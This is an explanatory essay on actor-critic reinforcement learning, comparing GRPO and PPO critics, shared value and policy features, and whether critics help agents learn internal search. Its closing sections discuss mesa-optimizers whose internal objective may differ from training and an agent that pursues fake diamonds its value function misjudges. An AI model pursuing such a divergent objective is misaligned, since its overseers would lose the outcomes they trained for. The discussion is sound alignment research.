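To test the formula, Wei and colleagues measured c and ν on very large batches and predicted the cosines for smaller ones. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. GRPO's noise scale grew with the length of the task, from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200 in HalfCheetah, and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. A single reward multiplies the score of every action in an episode, so each extra action can add noise.

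### Where GRPO caught up

The study counted one method as ahead if its average score was higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference.

In Pendulum with 5 actions, GRPO led at every batch size. With 25 actions, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 256 and the other two PPO versions at 1,024. With 200 actions, it overtook the heavily bootstrapped version only at the largest batch size, 65,536, where it tied with the other two.

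HalfCheetah was harder for GRPO. With 5 actions, GRPO led from a batch size of 16 onward. With 25 actions, it overtook PPO with heavy bootstrapping at 4,096 and tied with the medium version at 16,384, the largest size in that test, but the light version was still ahead. With 200 actions, GRPO matched the heavy version, while the medium and light versions were still ahead at 65,536.

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 percentage points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. GRPO caught up with the light version by 256 and with the medium version by 1,024, and it stayed level with both. It overtook the heavy version at 1,024.

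PPO's lead was larger on the terminal tasks, which used only medium and light bootstrapping. At a batch size of 512, GRPO scored 32.9%, while PPO scored 37.5% with medium bootstrapping and 38.8% with light. At 2,048, all three scored within 0.6 points of one another.

Bootstrapping itself contributed little in Pendulum and HalfCheetah. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the light version at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. In VC-PPO, by contrast, setting λ = 1 lowered the score by 12 points. Length may explain the difference, since an answer of several thousand tokens has far more noise from later steps for bootstrapping to remove than an episode of 200 actions does.

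The critic's input may also explain some of PPO's lead in the longer tasks. In the control tasks, the critic received the reward accumulated so far, although the agent itself got no reward until the end. Even at λ = 1, this let the critic subtract the effect of earlier luck from each later action's credit, which GRPO's single group average can't do.

### What the critic costs and saves

For the language models, the study also estimated the H100 processor hours each run needed. On the terminal tasks, PPO with medium bootstrapping and a batch size of 128 did about as well as GRPO with a batch size of 512, using 91 hours instead of 342. The PPO figure leaves out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 hours and was shared by all the PPO runs. Even with all 50 hours added, this PPO run needed less than half as much processor time as the GRPO run.

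PPO's advantage over GRPO disappeared with large budgets. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO on the terminal tasks with 18% to 29% less processor time. In mathematics, GRPO reached the highest average score of any method at a batch size of 1,024, and no larger batch did better.

The terminal results need the most caution because each configuration was trained only once. The error estimates come from testing the same trained model eight times, so they don't measure how much the results might vary between training runs.

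The language-model critics also received privileged information. In mathematics, this was the correct answer and a worked solution. The study also trained mathematics critics without this information. By the last token, explained variance was 0.97 for the privileged critic and 0.53 for the other, but the actors' average test scores differed by no more than 0.3 points. On the terminal tasks, the critic received the hidden grading tests and the target state, and the study reports no comparison with a critic that lacked them. Such a critic might save less computing time on those tasks.

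### When sampling can replace the critic

The results depend on which of the critic's jobs sampling has to take over. Sampling can easily estimate the value of a prompt. If the chance of success is one half, the average of 16 answers has a standard error of 0.125, and the actor can learn from all 16. This is probably why GRPO works so well on short problems, where PPO's critic may contribute little beyond distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones.

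Larger batches can also make up for GRPO's noisier updates. Since shared credit points in the right direction on average, enough attempts will reveal which steps helped. Longer tasks make this approach require more computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports about 500 tokens for simple mathematics answers and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition answers. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an early command ruins such an attempt, GRPO penalizes all the sensible commands that follow just as heavily.

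The critic's hardest job to replace is estimating values partway through an attempt. VinePPO does this by sampling continuations from each step. With nine continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs about 90 extra continuations and a 64-turn attempt needs about 576. The agent's environment must also be returned to the same state before each continuation. For a mathematics problem, giving the language model its earlier text again is enough, but as Zhang points out, this doesn't restore files that the agent has changed or a website it has used.

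OPPO avoids the extra continuations when the correct answer is known. It compares how probable each token is when the model is given that answer and when it isn't, then uses the ratio to update a running estimate of the chance of success by Bayes' rule. This takes one extra pass through the model per response. OPPO improved on GRPO and similar methods by up to 6 points on one benchmark, with larger gains on longer responses. But it needs a reference answer that makes the right steps more probable, and many open-ended tasks have no such answer.

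A critic is therefore most useful when attempts are long, expensive or impossible to restart, and when the budget allows only small batches. A trained critic can also score a new, half-finished answer without completing it, as a search requires of its evaluator, but benchmark scores don't record the loss of this ability. GRPO's average applies only to one prompt, and the algorithm discards it after the update. No separate part can score unfinished answers after GRPO training, so any such ability would have to come from the actor.

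## Value prediction as a second task for shared layers

A language model's critic is usually a separate network, so the actor loses only the critic's predictions when the critic is removed. But agents that learn games from images often have one network that outputs both the policy and the value, so training the critic also changes the layers that the actor uses. Value prediction becomes an auxiliary task, an extra task whose main benefit is the features it creates. Features are the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from its input.

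### The combined loss

In a shared network, a trunk of common layers computes the features. The actor's head converts them into action probabilities, and the critic's head converts them into a value. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, such a network needs a single loss that combines the two objectives. As a quantity to minimize, it is

L = L_policy + c_v L_value − c_e H

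For one step, the simplest policy loss is −Âₜ ln π(aₜ|sₜ), and the value loss is ½(V̂(sₜ) − yₜ)². H is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally probable, so subtracting it from the total loss favors policies that keep trying different actions. The coefficients c_v and c_e weight the value loss and the entropy, with values such as 0.5 and 0.01.

Each head gets only the gradients of the terms it affects, while the trunk gets the sum.

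| Part of the network | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Actor's head | ∇L_policy − c_e ∇H |
| Critic's head | c_v ∇L_value |
| Trunk | ∇L_policy + c_v ∇L_value − c_e ∇H |

The two tasks can push a feature in opposite directions. Suppose the commuter takes the back road, which had a probability of 0.3, and the drive goes six minutes better than predicted. A trunk feature z has a weight of 1 in the critic's output and −0.5 in the actor's preference for the back road. The policy loss pushes z down by 6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 2.1 units, because a lower z makes the back road more probable. With c_v = 0.5, the value loss pushes z up by 0.5 × 6 = 3 units, because a higher z raises the predicted value. Ignoring entropy, z rises by 0.9 units times the step size. This makes the back road slightly less probable, unless the change in the actor's head offsets it. With c_v = 0.35, the two pushes would cancel.

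With shared layers, the critic also changes in response to the policy gradient, not just its own prediction errors. The policy gradient alters the features that the critic's head uses, so the critic's predictions can change even where they were already right.

### Learning features from rare rewards

As in the basic actor-critic loop, the policy and value gradients can both use the same prediction error. But when the choice of action makes little difference, the policy gradients from different actions nearly cancel, while the value gradients add up.

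Suppose a commuter's only reward is 1 for getting home before the film. At one junction, the chance of success is 0.52 by one road and 0.48 by the other, and the commuter takes each road half the time. The true value is therefore 0.5. If the critic outputs 0.2, the average value error is 0.3, while the average policy gradient with respect to the better road's preference is only 0.01. The average value error would exceed two standard errors after about 11 evenings, and the average policy gradient after about 3,400. The shared layers can therefore learn to recognize promising situations long before the actor learns which road is better.

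Until the agent finds a reward, value errors don't help the shared layers learn to tell states apart. If the critic starts out predicting 0 everywhere, every error is zero, as in Barto's example of the monkey reaching for food. If its first outputs are random, the errors only train it to output 0 everywhere, which doesn't require features that distinguish states.

### From A3C to UNREAL

Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which trains many copies of an agent in parallel, in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its actor and critic typically shared every layer except the outputs. For simulated robots, Mnih and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate networks but thought this detail was unlikely to be crucial.

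Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, gave A3C more to predict. Their agent, UNREAL, stores its latest 2,000 steps and uses them for three extra losses:

- **Value function replay** repeats the critic's regression on stored sequences, so the trunk gets more training from value errors.
- **Reward prediction** uses three frames to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half the training examples contain a reward, however rare rewards are in play. This doesn't bias the actor or the critic's values, because neither uses the prediction.
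- **Pixel control** learns which actions most change each region of the image, so it can train the trunk even before the agent finds any reward.

UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D games, while A3C averaged 54%. UNREAL also matched A3C's best performance about ten times faster. Each extra task helped, so value replay accounts for only part of the improvement.

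Training A3C to reconstruct its input images sped up early learning on three maze levels but lowered the final scores. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that reconstruction put too much weight on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects were rarely visible.

### Which features value prediction creates

If the critic's head is linear, predicting one value function requires only one feature, the value itself. The shared layers could discard everything else about the state, and the critic could still predict the value perfectly. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore considers agents that learn to predict the values of many policies, which should give them good features.

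Most policies are uninteresting, so the paper focuses on the value functions of a much smaller set, called adversarial value functions. Each one maximizes a weighted sum of the values of all states. If every weight is positive, this gives the value function of the best policy. Weights can also be negative, which favors policies that do badly from the negatively weighted states. An environment with n states has at most 2ⁿ adversarial value functions.

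*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) proves that, under several auxiliary tasks, features converge during training to subspaces that depend on the environment's transition operator, which describes how likely each state is to lead to each other state. Transitions may matter because, by the Bellman equation, a state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it. Two states that look different but lead to the same place can therefore share features.

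*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) used the same approach to study which tasks help when rewards are sparse. One candidate is predicting random cumulants, which are arbitrary signals that replace the reward. Unlike the real reward, these signals vary from the start of training.

An ordinary critic predicts one value function at a time, but that function changes as the policy changes, so the shared layers have to support a series of value functions over training. The theory doesn't establish whether the resulting features also suit the actor.

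### Distilling value into the actor's features

In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues compared PPO with shared and separate policy and value networks on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. PPO did much worse with separate networks. They suspected that sharing matters so much in Procgen because the inputs are images, and noted that it is often unnecessary with simpler inputs.

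But the two objectives can interfere when they share layers, and both normally train on the same data the same number of times. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) keeps the shared features while avoiding most of these problems. It uses separate networks for the actor and the critic, gives the actor's network an extra value head, and alternates between two training phases.

1. In the policy phase, the actor and critic train separately for 32 rounds of PPO, and the algorithm stores the states and value targets.
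2. In the auxiliary phase, the actor's network makes six passes over all the stored data. The spare head learns to predict the value targets, which also trains the layers below it. The critic gets extra training on the same data.

The loss for the actor's network in the second phase is

L_joint = ½ E[(V̂_aux(s) − y)²] + β E[KL(π_old, π)]

V̂_aux is the spare head's output, and KL measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the phase began. The features can therefore change a lot while the policy stays nearly the same. This transfer of what one network has learned into another is called distillation.

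PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every Procgen game. One pass over each batch was nearly optimal for the actor, while value training benefited from several more. Cobbe and colleagues judged that the shared features mattered more in these games than the critic's greater accuracy.

"Phasic Policy Gradient" also tests a single-network version that blocks the value gradient from reaching the trunk during the policy phase, so the trunk learns to predict value only in the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks, so the benefit depends more on when the trunk learns about value than on having two networks. Running the auxiliary phase too often made results worse.

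### When value identifies the level

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on new levels.

The main example is Ninja, where the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two levels begin with scenes that differ only in colors and backgrounds. The correct action is the same in both, but a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the starting values would be about 7.9 and 6.1.

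Nothing in the opening scene causes this difference, so the critic can predict it only by recognizing the level, for instance by its black or blue background. In a shared network, the actor's features include such details too. The actor may learn to rely on them and do badly in a new level with a blue background.

Raileanu and Fergus kept the value gradient out of the actor's network. But the policy gradient alone is sparse and noisy, so they had the actor's network also predict the advantage of each action. An advantage compares actions within one state, so it should depend less on the level's length than the value does. They called this method decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC). A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's features so that another network can't predict from them which of two moments in a level came first.

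The table gives average scores over ten runs, with PPO's score set to 100.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the levels it had trained on, while the methods without value gradients did best on new levels. But PPG also beat PPO by about 50% on new levels, which is hard to explain if value prediction mainly encourages memorization.

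Training DAAC's actor network to predict the value instead of the advantage led to worse results on new levels of four games, even though the critic was still separate. This is the most direct evidence that value gradients can hurt generalization.

A comparison of PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels is weaker evidence. Agents trained on more levels did better on new levels and had larger value errors. But more levels make values harder to memorize and also improve generalization, so value errors and performance on new levels could rise together without either causing the other.

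### What separate networks learn

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the features themselves. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H is entropy, applied to any quantity instead of just the policy. Let Z be the features at one step and Z′ the features at the next. The four measures show how much the features reveal about the following:

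- **I(Z;L)**: which training level the agent is in. A high number means the features make memorizing levels possible.
- **I(Z;V)**: the discounted return from that step to the end of the episode.
- **I((Z,Z′);A)**: which action the agent took between the two steps.
- **I(Z;Z′)**: whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps.

The main experiments used all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps per game. Garcin and colleagues trained shared and separate versions of PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close relative of PPG from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). After training, they estimated each measure from 4,096 steps of play. The table shows how the features of PPO's separate actor and critic differed from those of the shared network.

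| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training level | −20% | +35% |
| Return | +37% | +41% |
| Action between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether steps are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features contained more information about the level, as expected from Raileanu and Fergus's argument, and far more about how one state follows another. The actor's features contained less information about both and more about actions. PPG and DCPG showed the same kind of specialization.

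Level information matters because it limits how much memorization can inflate an agent's scores. If the average return of an agent from any state lies between −D/2 and D/2, the expected gap between its returns on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² I(Z;L) / number of training levels)

where Z is the actor's features. With 200 levels and features that always identify the level, I(Z;L) is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the limit is 0.23D. Cutting the information by 20% lowers the limit by about 11%. The actual gap may be much smaller than the limit, so it needn't shrink by the same amount.

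Separate PPO also scored higher than shared PPO on both training levels and new ones. Two networks have more parameters than one, so the researchers compared models of 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. A separate model still outperformed a shared one with four times its parameters.

Size therefore doesn't explain the result, but the training schedule might explain part of it. The separate version trained the actor for one pass over each batch and the critic for nine, while the shared version trained both for three. Cobbe and colleagues had found that the actor needs only one pass and that value training benefits from more. The extra critic training may also be why separate PPO succeeded here after doing badly in their experiment.

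### Why the variety of the data matters

Separate PPO, which has no value gradients in the actor, beat shared PPO. PPG and DCPG also beat shared PPO, even though they gave the actor's features four times as many value updates. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of data in each round of value training. PPO's batches had 16,384 steps, while PPG's auxiliary phase combined 32 batches, for a total of 524,288 steps.

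Suppose a small batch contains one level with a blue background, and that level happens to be long. Learning that blue means a low value reduces the error on that batch. If a larger batch contains several blue levels of different lengths, color predicts value less well, and learning features such as the distance to the goal reduces the error more.

The same distinction appears when the features' information about value is split in two:

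I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V)]

The first term is information about value that remains useful once the level is known. The bracketed part comes from recognizing the level. Value training can increase either.

To test the explanation, Garcin and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment by Kaixin Wang and colleagues that varied the size of PPG's auxiliary batches. Level information increased mainly because of the extra updates, while scores and value information increased only when the batches were large and varied. Value prediction therefore seems to help the actor when the data make memorizing levels a poor way to predict value.

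Other auxiliary tasks fit this pattern. Altering the input images, which adds variety directly, improved scores for all three algorithms. Training the actor's features to predict the environment's dynamics helped PPG and DCPG, which use large batches, but not PPO. Garcin and colleagues suggest that learning what holds across levels matters more than which quantity is predicted.

Adding advantage prediction to a separate actor made no noticeable difference in these experiments. DAAC's gains may therefore have come mostly from keeping value gradients out of the actor's network, and less from the advantage loss than Raileanu and Fergus supposed.

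*DNA* (2022) separates the networks for a different reason, arguing that the policy gradient is much noisier than the value gradient and that the two need different training settings. Its algorithm also distills value into the actor's network, but only from the current batch. The two explanations are compatible, since separating the networks changes both the features and the training settings.

Work from 2026 adds evidence from other tasks but does not directly repeat Garcin and colleagues' experiments. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts DAAC because its agent has to generalize to new tasks. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) instead tests actors that use features trained only on the critic's loss. Compared with training the features on both losses, this made each agent's learning steadier but reduced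 total revenue. This suggests that an actor can use a critic's features even when they are not the best features for it.

### Features that cannot support the best policy

Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary assembly line to show how much the needs of the actor and the critic can differ. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each, earning more for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends after the last part, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective one.

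Ideal features are defined as the smallest set that still allows the best possible result. The actor only needs to distinguish a good part from a defective one. It doesn't need to know how many parts are left.

The critic's ideal features are the opposite of the actor's: they contain the number of parts left and nothing about the current part. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and rewards are not discounted. Under the best policy, the value with ten parts left is 10, whether the current part is good or defective.

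An actor that had only these features couldn't tell good parts from bad ones. If half the parts are defective, its best policy is to reject everything, which earns an average of 5 from ten parts instead of 10. Accepting everything would earn only about 1 because the episode would soon end. So an actor limited to features that predict the best policy's value perfectly may be unable to carry out that policy.

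The example depends on the features being as small as possible. A large enough trunk could represent both the condition of the part and the number left, so sharing isn't always harmful. But a smaller trunk may not have room for everything the actor needs. A planner that used the critic's features to compare actions could have the same problem.

### A separate critic still changes the data

Surprisingly, the separate actor's features in the table of percentages contained 37% more information about returns than the shared network's, although no value gradient reached them. In separate PPO, the critic affects the actor only through the advantage estimates.

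Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor's network might learn from the advantages to extract value information from the images, which they call implicit knowledge transfer. Alternatively, the advantages might change the policy so that the agent visits states whose images contain more value information. In that case, the actor's features would contain more of it even if the network were no better at extracting it.

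To tell these apart, they measured the information in the observations, O, and calculated the share that the features retained:

C = min(I(Z;V) / I(O;V), 1)

Knowledge transfer should raise this share, while a change in the data should raise I(O;V). The share was 89.3% for shared PPO and 90.1% for the separate actor, a difference well within the measurement error, but I(O;V) did increase. For PPO, these results favor the explanation that the data changed. The test can't distinguish the two explanations for PPG and DCPG, because they distill value into the actor directly.

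Separate PPO also played better, so it may simply have reached different states. But changing only the critic's training had a similar effect. When the critic was given an extra objective called MICo, which arranges features according to differences in state values, the observations contained more value information in most cases, even though MICo lowered PPO's scores.

Garcin and colleagues conclude that a separate critic tends to steer the actor toward data that suit the critic's objective. The critic's loss sends no gradient to the actor, so this would be a side effect of the advantages. Chung and colleagues similarly found that a baseline can change what an agent tries next. The experiments by Garcin and colleagues don't establish how the steering happens.

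The change in data usually came with worse performance, even when the extra objective made the critic more accurate. One exception was combining advantage prediction for the actor with MICo for the critic. Advantage prediction alone had little effect on PPO and MICo alone was harmful, but together they raised scores sharply. The value information in the observations also fell, so the actor's extra task may have offset the critic's influence on the data.

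## How an evaluator can form before any search exists

Actor-critic training produces an evaluator in a system that does no search. This matters because search is hard to learn from reward alone.

Search needs a model, an evaluator and a selection step. A commuter who could predict where each road leads but couldn't tell a good outcome from a bad one would choose no better than before, and neither would one who could judge outcomes but not predict them.

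Gradient descent changes a parameter only if a small change in it would alter the objective. If the output of one part of a network doesn't affect actions, changing that part doesn't affect the reward, so the reward gives it no gradient. The reward would therefore be unable to train any part of search until the other parts existed.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a general version of this argument. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach an algorithm only if performance rises at nearly every step along the way. Search may not meet this condition, because much of the algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all.

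### A toy with two parameters

Suppose the back road brings a reward of 1 and the motorway 0. The actor gives the back road a score of s·e and the motorway a score of 0. Here e is a learned evaluation of where the back road leads, and s is the strength with which that evaluation affects the choice. The commuter takes the back road with probability p = σ(s·e), which is also the expected reward. Its gradients are

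∂p/∂s = p(1 − p)e and ∂p/∂e = p(1 − p)s

If s and e both start at 0, both gradients are 0, so the commuter learns nothing despite taking the back road on half of all evenings and collecting the reward each time.

Adding a critic loss, ½(e − 1)², trains e to predict the back road's reward. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so e is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n steps. The table shows what happens while s stays at 0.

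| Steps | Evaluation e | Reward's gradient on s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

After ten steps, the evaluation has not influenced any drive, but using it would now increase the reward. If training then begins to adjust s, s passes 0.5 within about 24 more steps.

The critic loss also fixes the evaluation's sign, by making e a prediction of reward. The reward alone doesn't determine the sign, because it depends only on the product s·e, so s = e = −1 would earn as much as s = e = 1. With both at −1, e would be low for a good outcome and the actor would prefer low scores.

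When s is above 0, however, the reward also pushes e upward, because a higher e makes the back road more likely whether or not e is accurate. At s = 0.5, the two pushes balance at an e of about 1.12, which is 12% too high. The critic stays accurate only if the actor's gradient can't reach it.

### Slow rather than impossible

Real networks start with small random weights, not exact zeros. If s and e both start at 0.01 and only the reward trains them, they grow by 2.5% per step and reach 0.5 after about 160 steps. If they start at 0.0001, they take about 345 steps. The critic loss raises e from 0.01 to 0.5 in seven steps.

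The delay is much longer when three parts depend on one another. Suppose the score is s·e·m, where s, e and m are the quality of the search, the evaluator and the model's predictions. If all three start at 0.01, they take about 3,900 steps to reach 0.5. If a critic has already raised e to 1, the other two reach 0.5 in only about 160 steps.

Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls every parameter toward zero, can turn this delay into failure. At a decay rate of 0.01, three equal parts grow only if they start above 0.04, and otherwise they shrink. If e is already at 1, the other two grow even when they start at 0.01. The exact figures depend on the toy model, but they show why training one part separately can help far more than its share of the system would suggest.

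### Parts that are useful on their own

The argument also weakens if part of search is useful for something else. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes how evaluation could develop in the actor without a critic. It names four conditions: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory, and training on varied tasks. Under these conditions, an agent benefits from representing whether its actions have brought it closer to valuable states.

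A commuter lost in a strange town might remember how promising things looked five minutes ago and turn back if they look worse now. This takes an evaluator and a memory, but no model and no list of candidate routes. The evaluation affects actions from the beginning, so the reward can train it.

This behavior is more like a thermostat's control than like search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* distinguishes learned control from learned search, and argues that the most useful definition of an internal optimizer shouldn't require explicit search. Control matters here because it may be a halfway stage, in which an evaluator already guides actions and a model could later make the evaluator more useful.

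Conjecture argues that planning may follow. An agent that doesn't know which version of a task it faces should choose according to

P(a | h) = Σ P(a | ψ, h) P(ψ | h)

where h is its history, a is the best action, and ψ is a possible version of the task. If the bridge is open with probability 0.7, which would make the back road best, and closed otherwise, the back road is the best action with probability 0.7. One way to estimate such a sum is to sample a few possible worlds, work out the best action in each and weigh the results, which resembles planning. But a network could also learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once, as the article concedes. It calls its own evidence for learned planning weak.

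### What the actor can read

In the toy model, the evaluation can affect the choice of action as soon as it exists. In a real system, whether it can depends on how engineers connect the actor and the critic. The conditions below are inferences from network design, not experimental findings.

If the critic is a separate network, as it usually is for language models, the actor can't access anything inside it. The critic still affects the actor through the advantages, but an actor that learned to search would need its own evaluator. Distillation, as in Phasic Policy Gradient, can help create one.

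With a shared trunk, the actor's head receives the features that carry value, but not the critic's value estimate. This matters little if the critic's head is linear, since the actor's head can learn the same weighted sum. The bigger problem is that the estimate describes only the present state. At the commuter's junction it is −27, and adding −27 to the scores of both roads leaves their probabilities unchanged, because these depend only on the difference between the scores. Weighting the estimate differently for each road would only create a habit, such as taking the motorway whenever the evening is going well. To compare the roads by their outcomes, the commuter needs a separate evaluation for each predicted outcome, −20 and −30.

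A critic that predicts action values gives each road a separate score. Choosing the road with the highest score requires no model. This isn't search, because the scores come from past experience with those actions rather than from predicting new outcomes and evaluating them.

Search therefore has to run the evaluation again on states that the agent has only predicted. In a network whose layers each run once with their own weights, the layers that evaluate the present state can't run again, so later layers would need their own copy of the evaluation. The critic's loss might help create this copy, because a state's value depends on the states that follow, and predicting and evaluating those states can make the critic more accurate. This could train both a model and an evaluator in the shared layers. But an ordinary critic predicts the average result of the current policy, so its loss doesn't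 require a separate score for each option.

A recurrent network can reuse an evaluation more easily because it applies the same weights on every pass and keeps a memory between passes. If it stores a predicted state in the same form as an observed one, the existing evaluation can score both. A network that repeats a block of layers within one time step could do the same. Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favor internal search, because it stores intermediate results and gives the network more time to compute.

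Written reasoning offers another way, because a language model can write down a plan and then process it with the same layers that process any other text. If its critic is separate, though, the actor must evaluate the plan using features it has learned itself.

| Design | Evaluation the actor can read | How it could score a predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | None from the critic | With an evaluator of its own |
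| Shared trunk, one pass | Value features of the present state | With a second copy in later layers |
| Shared trunk, recurrent or repeated layers | The same features | By running the same layers again |
| Written reasoning, separate critic | None from the critic | By reading its own plan, with features it has learned |

Engineers can also build the reuse in. TreeQN, an agent by Farquhar and colleagues, runs a tree search over its internal state representations while it computes action values. Hubinger and colleagues cite it as an example and suggest that a DQN agent with a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm. TreeQN's designers supplied the search procedure, so it shows only that a network can carry out such a search.

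### When training might favor internal search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call a learned network that does this a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because another optimizer, the training algorithm, produced it. The network's internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

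Their strongest argument is about variety. Suppose training has to prepare a network for N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. Training spreads what is left over all N situations, while the network can apply its own search in full to whichever one it meets. The total for each situation is

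(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 bits, and search uses 2,000 of them but adds 5 bits for each situation. With 100 situations, a network without search gets 100 bits for each, while one with search gets 80 + 5 = 85. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 10 bits for each, while the one with search gets 8 + 5 = 13. The two are equal at 400 situations.

In this model, search would take fewer bits to build if the actor could reuse the critic's evaluation. If reuse reduced the requirement from 2,000 bits to 1,200, search would be worth building for 240 or more situations. But the model describes which solution would be best, not whether gradient descent can reach it, so the joint requirement remains.

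A rule for finding a path through any maze can be shorter than a list of all the turns in one long maze. So if training favors simple algorithms, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that the shortest program is often very slow. One of the shortest sorting programs, for example, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent has to work within a fixed budget, for example about 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for improving a direct policy. The essay therefore predicts heuristics, except in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.

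In the discussion, one commenter objected that efficient search doesn't list millions of options. The commenter argued that people solve hard problems largely through subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and that a network might likewise use heuristics to search a few good candidates. The essay's author replied that a method that considers so few options is hardly search.

The budget argument is strong for a network that has to answer in one pass, but weaker for language models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, because their budget grows with the length of the text. A good evaluator also reduces the computation that search needs, since the planner can abandon poor partial plans early. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to discourage internal search, so the dispute is partly about which constraints matter most in training.

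### A planner designed to consult values

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety through theories of the brain, starts from a different design in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). He assumes that advanced AI will have a world model, a value function and a planner, all of which keep learning. The planner uses the world model to predict what would happen and the value function to judge whether that would be desirable. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain in similar terms, with one subsystem that models the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work.

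This design avoids the joint requirement because evaluation is connected to choice from the start. In the toy, this means fixing s above 0 and learning e. The design also makes reuse easier. Byrnes's value function takes the world model's internal variables as input, so it can score imagined situations the same way as real ones, and even abstract ideas such as differentiating both sides of an equation.

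His best argument for such a value function is that agents discover new subgoals. Suppose an agent values inventing a better microscope and then realizes that a smaller laser would make this possible. The smaller laser must then acquire its own value, or the agent won't work toward it. A fixed reward signal might not include any reward for smaller lasers, but a learned value function can pass value from the goal to the means.

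Byrnes doesn't claim that a built-in planner explains how an ordinary actor-critic agent would learn to plan. His examples are MuZero, whose designers supplied its search, and the human brain, where the animal evidence is relevant to his case. His account therefore supports the claim that a planner can use a learned evaluator, but it offers little evidence that an agent with an evaluator will develop planning.

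The value function also doesn't have to match the reward. *My AGI Threat Model* gives the example of a person who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she was in love and later found out she had the flu. Learning had assigned the feeling to the wrong cause. A planner that consults a value function would act on such mistakes.

### Values in the actor's habits

Other writers place an agent's values mainly in the habits that training has strengthened. One participant in the discussion of *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* instead describes an agent with an action network, a value network and a world model. Tree search proposes actions and predicts their results, and the agent takes the action whose predicted outcome the value network scores highest. On this view, the value network's scores determine what the agent pursues, even when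 they are wrong.

The opposing participant argues that the agent's planning is itself learned. Suppose reward has trained an agent to produce diamonds, and its value function would also score a certain kind of fake highly. Training has strengthened thoughts about what diamonds look like and which methods have produced them, but it has given the agent no similar reason to think about flaws in its value function. The agent may therefore never consider making the fakes.

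This argument fits ordinary actor-critic training well. PPO's actor chooses actions without using the critic, so deleting the critic after training wouldn't change the agent's behavior. During training, a high score from the critic for a situation that never occurs can't strengthen any habit.

But new circumstances can make new options possible. One kind of fake diamond may have been possible in training, so the agent learned to give it no value, while another kind becomes possible only later. An agent that can invent unfamiliar ways to make diamonds may also come across this second kind of fake, without looking for flaws in its evaluator. If it then compares predicted outcomes by their scores, the error in the fake's score affects its choice. The agent's habits determine which plans it considers, but they don't protect it from a wrong score once it considers a plan.

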